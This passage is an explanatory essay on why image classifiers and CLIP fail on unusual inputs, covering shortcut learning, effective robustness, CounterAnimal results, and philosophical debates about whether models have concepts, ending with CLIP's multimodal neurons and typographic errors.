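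The definition, taken literally, covers any rule that works on familiar pictures but fails after a shift, whatever the reason. "Shortcut" is more useful as an explanation if it is limited to rules that depend on an accidental correlation, like the one between hospital and disease.

### Sheep on grass and goats on rock

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of sheep, 95% on grass and the rest on rock, and 1,000 of goats, 95% on rock and the rest on grass. One rule uses only the background, labelling photographs with grass "sheep" and those with rock "goat". Another uses only the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time on either background.

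| Pictures | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| The training set, or similar pictures | 95% | 90% |
| The same animals with the proportions reversed | 5% | 90% |
| Only sheep on rock and goats on grass | 0% | 90% |

Training for accuracy alone favours the background rule, because it makes 100 errors on the training set while the shape rule makes 200. Accuracy measures only how many errors a rule makes, so it doesn't reflect the fact that the background rule's errors are all of one kind.

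In this example, a network that combined the two cues would give the same answers as one that used only the background. The background favours one animal by 19 to 1, and the shape favours one by 9 to 1. When they disagree, as they usually do for a sheep on rock, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the animal the background suggests. A network that weighed both cues perfectly for its training pictures would therefore give that sheep a 68% probability of being a goat. It would still choose the wrong label, though with less confidence than if it used only the background.

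Ten times as many photographs in the same proportions would leave all these percentages unchanged, but a different mix would change them. If only 800 of every 1,000 animals stood on their usual ground, the background rule would be right 80% of the time and the shape rule would outweigh it. Extra photographs in the same proportions could still help by teaching the network to recognise shapes better. If it identified the shape correctly 97% of the time, the shape would favour one animal by about 32 to 1, enough to outweigh the background.

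A model can also rely on a cue because it is easier to learn, even if it is no more accurate. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right, so either position or shape was enough to tell them apart. A simple three-layer network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. A convolutional network can't take this shortcut, because its design makes position hard to use.

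The usual training procedure does little to make a network learn a second cue, because once an easy cue has brought the probability of the right label close to 1, there is almost no error left to correct. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) also describes how, if an easy feature is enough to classify the training pictures correctly, networks tend to learn it instead of the features that make the object what it is.

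### What each explanation predicts

If missing data causes the failures, training on a broader range of pictures should close the accuracy gap between ordinary and unusual ones. If the cause is a learning method that favours easy cues, some of the gap should remain wherever a cue stays correlated with the label, even in a very large dataset.

If a model improves after training on broader data, the result fits both explanations, because new kinds of picture fill gaps and also break old correlations. Researchers can learn more by adding pictures without changing the mix, looking for cues that remain correlated in very large collections, or training two networks differently on the same pictures.

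### The drop that better models shared

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet, called ImageNetV2, by imitating the original procedure. It contains no deliberately odd objects, and people do about equally well on both sets, but most ImageNet models scored about 12 percentage points lower on the new one.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to see what reduces such drops in accuracy. They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new pictures, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the new pictures, but it loses 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

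Their solution was a measure called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the typical shifted accuracy of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. The team estimated β from 78 models trained only on ImageNet, by converting accuracies to log odds and fitting a straight line. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test typically score 68% on the shifted one, and those that score 90% typically score 80% (invented figures). The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and the second has −4 points.

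On ImageNetV2, the line fitted the ordinary models almost perfectly. Newer designs scored higher on both tests but stayed on the line, so they were no more robust than expected from their accuracy. Most methods meant to increase robustness didn't help either. Training against tiny adversarial changes did raise effective robustness to small differences between video frames, by 6.7 points on average in one collection. But it lowered overall accuracy so much that these models scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than models without this training.

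Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only approach that helped with several kinds of natural shift, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Noisy Student, the network that did best on rotated objects in 2022, gained 1.1 points after training on Google's collection of 300 million pictures, while an older network trained on the same collection scored −0.23. The data alone therefore didn't determine the result, but the two networks differ in too many ways to tell which part of the method mattered.

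In 2021, John Miller and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of a training set, as Taori's team had done earlier. Networks trained on smaller subsets were less accurate, but their effective robustness was unchanged. A random subset of the sheep and goat images has about the same share of sheep on grass as the full set, so the background remains as useful for telling the animals apart.

### Why CLIP lost less

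CLIP was the first model to break clearly with this pattern. It lost only about 6 points on ImageNetV2. On ObjectNet's unusual poses, it named more than twice as many objects as an ImageNet classifier with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs. But CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so these results don't show which difference was responsible.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness. They relied on the earlier experiments with random subsets to assess the effect of the number of pictures, and ran their own tests for the other four causes.

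| Possible cause | Comparison | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pictures | Random subsets of one training set | None |
| Text during training | The same photographs with captions or with class labels | None |
| Wording of the candidate answers | More than 100 versions, some with random words added | None beyond the effect of lower accuracy |
| Training by matching similar pairs | Several such methods, trained on ImageNet without text | Little or none |
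| Choice of pictures | A broad Flickr collection instead of ImageNet | Large |

To test the effect of text, the team recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network to match the photographs with this text, as CLIP does, and another to predict their class labels. Both networks followed the same trend, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

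They then trained a network on about 15 million Flickr photographs without their captions, and fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same photographs with their full captions. Text seems to help mainly by making it easy to assemble a varied collection, since nobody has to label the pictures by hand.

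This is good evidence that the choice of pictures matters more than the captions do, but weaker evidence about which property of the pictures matters. Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of the web data, but they compared whole collections and didn't vary diversity by itself. The networks trained on recovered captions were also inaccurate, scoring at most 31.5% on ImageNet when they used the captions as written. Comparing them with OpenAI's much more accurate CLIP therefore assumes that the trend lines hold over a wide range of accuracy.

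### Removing the look-alikes

CLIP may simply have been trained on pictures like the test pictures. That would support the narrowest form of the data explanation, in which a model recognises a sheep in a car only after training on very similar photographs. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION, an open collection of web pictures and the text that accompanied them.

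Overlap between training and test images may have raised CLIP's scores. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test made of black-and-white drawings, had near duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly named 69% of the sketches with near duplicates there, but only 35% of those with nothing similar.

The team therefore removed the LAION pictures that closely resembled test pictures and trained CLIP again on the rest. For each test picture, they found the most similar ImageNet training picture and removed every LAION picture that was even more similar. The remaining LAION pictures were no more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's were. For the sketches, this removed 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures.

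Removing the near copies lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on normal photographs would be expected to reach about 14% on the sketches. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles, removing the near copies lowered CLIP's accuracy only from 44.0% to 43.7%. Near copies therefore explain a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches and almost none of its advantage on ObjectNet.

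The experiment does not test a broader explanation based on the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left many sketches of other animals and objects. They leave open whether CLIP learned what dogs look like from photographs and what drawings look like from sketches of cats, then combined the two. Similarly, a model might recognise a sheep in a car after seeing sheep in fields and dogs in cars. The team also measured similarity with a CLIP model, which may miss resemblances that matter for a newly trained network.

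### Polar bears on grass

If web collections contain their own correlations, CLIP should still fail on images that break them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for such failures in photographs from iNaturalist. They labelled the background of each photograph and tested a CLIP model on every combination of animal and background. They kept the 45 kinds of animal for which accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds, and for each took the backgrounds with the highest and lowest accuracy. The resulting test, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 photographs with the easier backgrounds and 5,926 with the harder ones.

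The CLIP model used to select the photographs correctly classified 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. Its accuracy on vultures was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Its overall drop of 30 points is inflated because the team chose the photographs based on this model's errors, so results for other models are fairer evidence.

| Model | Training pictures | Easy half | Hard half | Drop (points) |
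|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp, 1 billion, strictly filtered | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | DataComp, 1 billion, strictly filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| Ordinary ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
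| Ordinary ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Training on five times as much LAION data barely changed the drop in accuracy, which is expected if the larger collection has much the same mix of animals and backgrounds. Filtered data and larger models both helped. Filtering may have changed the mix, while a larger model may be better at recognising the animal itself, like the network in the invented example whose accuracy on shapes rose to 97%.

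The ImageNet models lost less than most of the CLIP models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP isn't always more robust. But selecting the test with a CLIP model put CLIP models at a disadvantage, and ImageNet-A is biased against ImageNet models in the same way, so neither set shows which kind of model relies more on backgrounds in general.

Two early vision-language models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, fell by only 8 and 10 points, but they started at 48% and 40%. MiniGPT-4 lost 17% of its correct answers, about the same share as OpenAI's larger CLIP model, which fell from 85% to 70%.

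Wang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model with one reliable feature and one accidental one, that CLIP's training method learns the accidental feature when that feature correlates strongly enough with the text and makes up a large enough part of the image. In an experiment with coloured backgrounds, models fine-tuned with CLIP's method were no more robust than models fine-tuned in the ordinary way. This agrees with the earlier finding that captions alone add no robustness.

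### Is the background to blame?

Polar bears on grass may also differ from those on snow in pose, distance and lighting. A vulture in the sky, for example, has its wings spread, while one in a tree has them folded. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) adds that CounterAnimal contains many duplicates and pictures in which the animal isn't visible.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to measure the background's share of the errors directly. Their method groups similar patches of a picture, hides each group from CLIP in turn, and records how much the picture's match with the predicted label drops. If the most important regions lie mainly outside the animal, the error counts as background-driven. By this measure, the background explained about 6% of the errors in the easy half of CounterAnimal and 7% in the hard half. Confusions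 between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, were far more common.

These figures probably understate the effect of the background, because a cue can change the answer without being the main evidence for it. Suppose a spotted coat favours "jaguar" over "cheetah" by 3 to 1, and open grassland favours "cheetah" by 5 to 1. The network answers "cheetah" because of the grass. But nearly all the evidence that the animal is a spotted cat comes from the animal itself, so hiding the animal would reduce the match with "cheetah" most, and the method would attribute the error to the animal.

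Agarwal and colleagues' own test suggests a larger effect. They used an image editor to put objects from 33 classes on 20 kinds of background, which lowered CLIP's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. However, they compared the edited images with the original photographs, so the drop includes any damage done by the editing. In the cut-and-paste experiments of 2020, pasting alone caused most of the loss for one model.

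Waterbirds, an older test, uses pictures of the same birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of land birds on land but 90.5% on water. Pose can't explain these differences because the birds are the same. CLIPpy, a modified model trained on only 12 million pictures, was less sensitive to the background than CLIP, which was trained on 400 million. This is hard to explain by missing data, and it suggests that design and training can reduce reliance on a cue.

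Some cues remain correlated with particular objects even in very large collections. Most photographs of a baby's pacifier probably include a baby, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that an early CLIP model's accuracy on pacifiers fell by 69.1% when there was no baby in the picture. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise to the background region that a network associated with the loggerhead, a sea turtle. CLIP's accuracy fell by 54 points, compared with 31 points for an ordinary classifier of the same design and 74 for ResNet-50. This is a single class, and the noise may also have disrupted the networks in other ways, but the background evidently still affected the model's predictions even though CLIP was trained on web data.

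Some of CLIP's errors fit neither explanation. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP is misled less by accidental visual correlations than simple classifiers are, but more by ambiguous labels and by writing in the picture. For example, the label "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, so a picture of the machine may match it well even if the label was meant for the bird.

### Does "distribution shift" only rename the problem?

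One objection to the data explanation is that it only restates the failure. Saying that a model fails on sheep in cars because they are outside its training distribution may mean only that it fails on pictures unlike those it was trained on. People, by contrast, can usually name an animal even in a place where they have never seen it.

The counter-reply is that a model can't be expected to succeed on data unlike its training data. This is most convincing when the training set contains no exceptions to the shortcut. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) rearranges the CounterAnimal photographs to create such a set, pairing similar animals such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken and showing each on only one kind of background during training. Nothing in those pictures indicates whether the label refers to the bird or to its surroundings, so a network that relies on the bird must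 do so because of its earlier training or its design. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in the stars and moons, where shape is the right answer only because people expect it to be.

Animals also rely on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by small differences in the colour of its walls. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

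But the reply doesn't justify the background rule in the sheep example, because the training set included 100 exceptions. A learner that maximised its score on the worst of the four combinations of animal and ground, instead of its overall score, would choose the shape rule, because the background rule scores 0% on sheep on rock and the shape rule scores 90%. The same pictures can therefore lead to either rule, depending on the training goal. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) similarly argues that some failures come from what a network has seen and how it learned to generalise, rather than from what it hasn't seen.

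A shift therefore explains a failure only if we specify what changed and why that change should matter. For example, if a model adds up evidence from the object and the background, we would expect the gradual fall in accuracy seen on ImageNet-OOC1k. Saying only that the images are outside the training data gives no reason to expect a gradual fall.

Geirhos and colleagues say a good test has a clear shift and a well-defined intended solution, and is difficult for most current models. The last condition saves effort, but it makes such tests a poor measure of how often models fail. ImageNet-A has the same problem.

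### Why both explanations can be true

A shift does harm only if it changes something the model's rule depends on. For example, suppose half the invented sheep and goats in a new test are lying down, the backgrounds are as before, and the shape rule is right on only 60% of those lying down.

| Test pictures | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training set | 95% | 90% |
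| Backgrounds reversed | 5% | 90% |
| Half the animals lying down | 95% | 75% |

A rule that identifies animals by background fails when the backgrounds are reversed, while a rule based on shape still works. Relying on the background is a shortcut that causes errors once the backgrounds change. The shape rule can fail without any shortcut, as when half the animals are lying down and the training data had too few examples of that pose. Adding more pictures of animals lying down would be the natural remedy. Consistent with this, the networks that handled rotated objects best had been trained on very large image collections.

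The distinction also explains why users get so little warning from a good overall score. In an unchanged field, the background rule looks better than the shape rule, so its user has no reason to suspect it. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, a 2026 paper in *PLOS Biology* by biologists at the University of Exeter, raises this problem. In a Polish account, Geekweek's *Złudzenie inteligencji. Modele AI nie radzą sobie w prawdziwym świecie* ("The illusion of intelligence. AI models can't cope in the real world"), Thomas O'Shea-Wheller gives the example of a model trained on stock photographs of cats, which will do well on other stock photographs, but that won't make it good at detecting cats in the wild. His colleague Katie Murray adds that such a model may seem very confident when it is wrong.

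O'Shea-Wheller concludes that the only reliable way to know how a model will perform is to test it in the situation where people will use it. This is sound advice for someone monitoring wildlife, who can follow it without knowing why the model makes errors. But a poor result at a new site doesn't show whether the model needs more pictures from that site or already has the necessary information and gives it the wrong weight.

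Removing the suspected cue at test time helps to distinguish the two explanations. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used software to outline each object, then either replaced everything else with grey or marked the object for the model's attention, and had existing models classify the result. Accuracy rose on all five of their tests with misleading surroundings, including CounterAnimal, and reached 100% on one test with cars. The models received no further training, so they must already have learned enough to recognise many of the objects they had misnamed. One of the two methods for choosing the right outline used the correct label, which a real user wouldn't have, so its results show what is possible rather than what users can expect.

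Retraining only the last layer is another way to separate the information a model has from how it weighs that information. This raised accuracy in the earlier study of uncommon settings, but it can also make a model less robust. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), CLIP's effective robustness fell significantly when the researchers kept its image encoder fixed and trained a new last layer on ImageNet. The encoder still supplied the same information, so the loss came from how the new layer had learned to weigh it. The paper also sorts the photographs in each class by how strongly they show accidental cues and compares accuracy at the two ends of the list. Reliance on such cues varied widely between classes, but different models tended to rely on them for the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This points to the data as a common source.

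## What the failures can show about understanding a concept

A shortcut or a gap in the training data may explain why a model labels a sheep in a car "dog". Neither explanation settles whether the model has the concept of a sheep, because "having a concept" can refer to at least three abilities.

| Ability | A question that tests it | Can an image classifier take the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting: telling sheep from other things | Which of these animals are sheep? | Yes |
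| Tracking: knowing what makes something a sheep when its appearance changes | A vet alters a sheep until it looks exactly like a goat. What is it now? | No, because it can't receive the animal's history |
| Inference: drawing conclusions from the fact that something is a sheep | This sheep has a stomach with four chambers. Does that lamb have one too? | No, because it can only output a label |

A vision-language model could take all three tests, but almost all unusual-input tests, including those with orange sheep and goats in trees, measure only sorting. A model can name an orange sheep by recognising its outline, without any idea of what makes it a sheep, so a correct answer on a recoloured image doesn't show tracking.

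### The raccoon and the skunk

Children acquire these abilities at different ages. In *The Development of Induction within Natural Kind and Artifact Categories*, Gelman (1988) taught children facts such as "This apple has pectin inside" and asked whether the facts were also true of other apples, a banana and a stereo. Earlier studies had found that children as young as three and a half base such inferences on what kind of thing an object is.

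Children take longer to learn to track what a thing is when its appearance changes. In experiments that the psychologist Frank Keil published in 1989, children heard a story about a raccoon that people had altered step by step. By the end it had a skunk's colouring and implanted glands that gave it a skunk's smell. When Keil asked whether the animal was now a raccoon or a skunk, the youngest children usually answered "skunk", while older ones increasingly said that it was still a raccoon. A filmed demonstration by JoVE, a publisher of science videos, recommends testing children aged five, seven and nine to show this change with age. In another of Keil's stories, someone made a tyre into a shoe, and children of all ages tended to accept that it had become a shoe.

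A five-year-old who answers "skunk" can still pick out raccoons in a picture book, so a child who fails at tracking may still be able to sort. Young children may also know more than this task shows, because following a long story about surgery takes memory and attention. Other experiments found that three- and four-year-olds already consider hidden properties when they reason about categories.

Adults can also know many facts about animals without fully understanding what animals are. Johnson (1998), in *Knowledge enrichment and conceptual change in folkbiology*, studied people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which people often speak much more fluently than their other abilities would suggest. The paper distinguishes learning more facts from changing the intuitive theory that organises them, and considers in what sense these people's concepts may be "superficial". The same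 distinction applies to a vision-language model that can recite facts about sheep.

A single photograph can't reproduce Keil's test. The altered raccoon looks exactly like a skunk, so "skunk" is the most reasonable answer from the picture alone. The tester would also have to give a vision-language model the animal's history, in words or in a series of pictures. The story should involve different animals, because the raccoon and the skunk appear in many textbooks and a model may have learned the expected answer from them.

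### The argument from failure

People who conclude from an error that a model doesn't understand what a sheep is seem to reason like this:

1. The change leaves the object what it was.
2. Anyone who understood the concept would therefore give the same answer as before.
3. The model gives a different answer.
4. So the model doesn't understand the concept.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them can be challenged.

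Some changes do affect what an object is. Keil's tyre became a shoe, a yellow minibus may be a school bus, and a cat's outline filled with elephant skin isn't clearly a picture of a cat. A tester can avoid this problem by using animals and changing only their place or pose, since a sheep in a car is still a sheep. The objection therefore limits which tests can support the argument, but it doesn't apply to that one.

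Sometimes the right answer does change, and the model wrongly keeps the old one, as when it counts four legs on a five-legged dog. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post, describes a similar failure. When experimenters swapped the positions of an object's parts, so that the part above was now below, people changed their classification and the network did not.

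### Knowing something and showing it

People can understand a concept and still change their answer when the input changes. Those who know what a dog is can mistake a fox for one at dusk, and people misname many rotated objects when they see them only briefly.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics to such cases. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they look longer at an object that floats without support. They know something about falling, but their poor hand control hides it.

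Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Experimenters can give the machine human limits, such as a model of the retina, or give people the machine's limits, such as a fixed list of labels. They can also adapt the task separately for people and machines. For example, people can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph that shows the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy drops steeply if the patch gets any smaller. Neural networks' accuracy fell gradually as the same patches shrank, and the researchers concluded that human recognition works fundamentally differently. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When another team chose patches by testing the network, the network's accuracy also dropped steeply.

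The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* of a related bias he calls "anthropofabulation", which means scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Critics of a model that misses a fifth leg may be comparing it with an attentive person who has plenty of time.

But one could use the distinction between performance and competence to excuse any failure, since some unknown obstacle might always be to blame. Anyone who defends a model this way should name the obstacle and show that the answers improve when it is removed. For objects that a network found and then lost, a correction rule recovered many of the right labels, which is some evidence of hidden competence. In *CounterCount*, directing attention to the altered parts closed less than a tenth of the gap, so this defence has not been shown to cover most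 of the errors.

One of Firestone's own examples doesn't meet this standard. Networks that labelled a cat in elephant skin "elephant" began to go by shape after experimenters trained them on pictures with swapped textures. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape all along but had no need to. But the training changed their weights, so their learning to use shape doesn't show that they could already do it. Firestone also says that English speakers who don't understand Mandarin lack the relevant competence. Similarly, if they learned Mandarin in a course, that wouldn't prove that they had known it beforehand.

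Other failures persist even when the test is fair. Firestone compares them to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee that researchers taught sign language because chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English. Nim learned some signs but no grammar, so his vocal tract wasn't the only obstacle. In 2018, Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on problems with simple drawings. The networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

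People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the drawings contained no fine detail that one side might miss. This makes a lack of competence the most likely explanation for those networks' failures. It doesn't show that neural networks in general can't represent sameness. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, note that later work has refuted parts of this criticism in simple artificial settings, though critics still make similar claims about large modern models.

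### Whether the model really changed its answer

The claim that a model changed its answer needs a comparison with a control picture, and Shane's sheep in cars had none.

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argues for testing models with controlled experiments, in which the researcher changes one property to test a specific hypothesis. It also argues that the tests should be severe, meaning that a model is likely to fail if, and only if, it is wrong in a way that matters. Many studies instead give a model a single score for how well it predicts people's answers or brain activity across pictures that differ in many ways at once. Brain-Score, a public ranking of such models, even averages over conditions that the original experimenters varied on purpose, such as photographs and line drawings.

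Bowers and colleagues criticise the claim that neural networks are good models of human vision. A network could recognise sheep differently from people and still have the concept, so their examples of unhumanlike processing don't directly support the argument from failure. Their use of controlled experiments does support it, because only a controlled test can show that the car caused the change. In reply, Schrimpf and colleagues object that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative models and avoid the public rankings, but they don't deny the value of controls. Another reply, *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), doesn't deny it either, and argues that a successful model has to explain both controlled experiments and observational data.

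A change in a model's first answer may also reflect only a small change in how it ranks the possible labels. Firestone imagines two people looking at Michelangelo's *David*. One says "man" and the other says "marble", but nobody would conclude that they see differently. Similarly, some networks label a teapot with the surface of a golf ball "golf ball", but "teapot" may be second in their ranking. A good test therefore records the whole ranking before and after the object is altered.

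If a model passes all these checks with sheep in a field but fails with a sheep in a car, its ability to sort sheep from other animals is limited. It clearly has some of that ability if it names nearly every sheep in a field, which the argument's conclusion overlooks by treating understanding as all or nothing. The failure is also not direct evidence about tracking or inference, because the test measured neither.

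### The argument from success

The converse argument, that a model has the concept of a sheep if it recognises sheep in strange places, assumes that a model without the concept would fail. But such a model might pass because it had learned from photographs very like those in the test.

A correct answer is stronger evidence that a model has a concept when a model without the concept would be less likely to give it, which is also the reasoning behind severe tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with a general ability to recognise sheep names a sheep in a car 95% of the time. A model that can only name pictures similar to its training pictures does so 90% of the time, because the web has many photographs of sheep in cars. A correct answer then favours the general ability by 95 to 90, which is almost no evidence. If the tester stages a new kind of scene on which the first model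 would still be right 95% of the time but the second only 20%, a correct answer favours the general ability by nearly 5 to 1.

CLIP's accuracy on household objects at odd angles barely fell when researchers removed images that closely resembled the test images from its training set, so close copies don't always explain a model's correct answers. But it isn't clear how different a picture must be from the training images before a correct answer counts as understanding. People also learn from examples, and we still say a child understands what a sheep is when its parents have pointed out many sheep.

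A model may also get the right answer for the wrong reason. Bowers and colleagues borrow the example of a digital clock that perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work by entirely different mechanisms. They also describe networks that learned to classify photographs by a single pixel, which experimenters had inserted in a different position for each category. Only a test that removed or moved the pixel would expose this shortcut.

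*Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* describes a similar dispute about inference, over whether language models succeed through memorisation and pattern matching or through humanlike knowledge of what follows from what. The paper finds that language models organise concepts in much the same way as knowledge bases such as WikiData. This is evidence that the models have learned more than a list of separate facts, but it doesn't show that a vision-language model applies this organisation to a sheep in an image.

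### What "sheep" represents if empty hillsides produce it

Azure's software tagged photographs of sheep and of empty green hillsides as "sheep". Suppose both kinds of photograph put the network into the same internal state, S, which produces the tag. The hillside tags are mistakes if S represents sheep, which is the natural interpretation, but not if S represents "sheep or green hillside".

This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor put in its best-known form in 1984. It arises for theories that explain what a thought is about by what causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a mental state caused by dogs, but also by foxes in poor light. A theory has to explain why the state means "dog" rather than "dog or fox", and so why applying it to a fox is a mistake.

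The printed tag "sheep" is wrong for a picture of an empty hillside because people use that English word for sheep. The tag's meaning comes from people's conventions, as a stop sign's does. If the network has a concept of its own, S must represent sheep without depending on those conventions.

In 1977, Dennis Stampe proposed counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions. This would exclude a fox seen in fog, but not the hillsides, because the photographs were clear enough for Shane to check that they were empty. Someone who confuses dogs and foxes even in good conditions may only have a representation of the dog family. By the same reasoning, S might represent something like pasture scenes.

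Other philosophers appeal to function. If rabbits that freeze when they see a dog survive more often, natural selection may give some of their neurons the function of detecting dogs. Critics reply that freezing at anything that looks like a dog would save the rabbits just as well, so selection can't settle whether the neurons represent dogs or things that look like dogs. Neural networks didn't evolve, but training also preserves weights that reduce errors. The weights that respond to hillsides reduced the network's errors on its training pictures, and so did those that respond to wool.

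Fred Dretske's solution relies on learning. A teacher trains a learner to respond to dogs, and any later response to a fox is an error. Fodor objects that nobody can say when a child has finished learning, but this is less of a problem for a network, because its makers can freeze the weights before release. His other objection still applies. If the learner had met a fox just before training ended, it would have responded as it does to a dog, so perhaps it learned "dog or fox". Similarly, a network shown an empty hillside at the end of training would have tagged it "sheep". An engineer would have marked that tag wrong, but only because the engineer already uses "sheep" to mean sheep, and the theory was supposed to explain meaning without relying on anyone's intentions.

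Fodor's own solution is asymmetric dependence. Foxes cause the dog state only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause it if foxes didn't. Fodor requires this dependence to hold in the present, not just in the past. Otherwise the theory would let in cases like Pavlov's dog, which salivates at a bell only because food once came with it. The hillsides seem to depend on sheep only in this past sense, since the network learned to respond to them because sheep stood on them in the training photographs.

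The hillsides are like the bell, because a hillside could still produce the tag if an engineer removed the trained network's response to wool. Shane's 2021 experiment suggests this, since Azure still gave the caption about a herd of sheep after she had erased the animals. On Fodor's theory, then, S would not mean "sheep".

No solution is generally accepted, and all of them also have trouble with human thoughts, so failing one of them doesn't alone show that a network lacks a concept. However, unusual-input tests can rule out some possible meanings of a tag. If the tag disappears when the sheep are removed and still appears when they are in cars or kitchens, it is no longer plausible that it means "sheep or green hillside".

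An unsuitable cause doesn't always produce an error. According to a note to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes people think of a dog without forming a false belief. Similarly, a person who sees a green hillside may think of sheep without believing that any are there. Azure's list of tags doesn't distinguish between what is in a picture and what it brings to mind.

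### A unit for spiders and Spider-Man

Researchers have also looked for concepts inside models. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the individual units of a version of CLIP. For each unit, they computed an image that strongly activated it and collected the existing pictures that activated it most. One unit responds to a picture of a spider, to the written word "spider", and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or in a drawing. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, compares it to a human neuron that responds to photographs and sketches of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name.

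This is good evidence that the model connects very different appearances of the same subject. A spider and the written word "spider" have no texture or outline in common, so the unit can't depend on one simple visual cue. But people know that neither Spider-Man nor the word is a spider, while the unit's activity doesn't indicate which of the three is in the picture. The disjunction problem therefore arises again, though other units may distinguish them.

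The connection between words and things also makes the model easy to mislead. Another unit responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and the researchers got CLIP to label a dog "piggy bank" by adding dollar signs to the picture. HOLO's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021) quotes another example, in which the researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple and the model classified it as an iPod.

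Writing is often a good clue, since a jar with "honey" on it usually contains honey. CLIP's training also rewarded it for matching pictures to text, so learning to read was useful. A person who sees the apple knows that the word names something other than the fruit. The model's answer confused the two, even though the apple was in full view. A model can therefore have a unit that responds to both an object and its name and still make a serious error in classifying an object.

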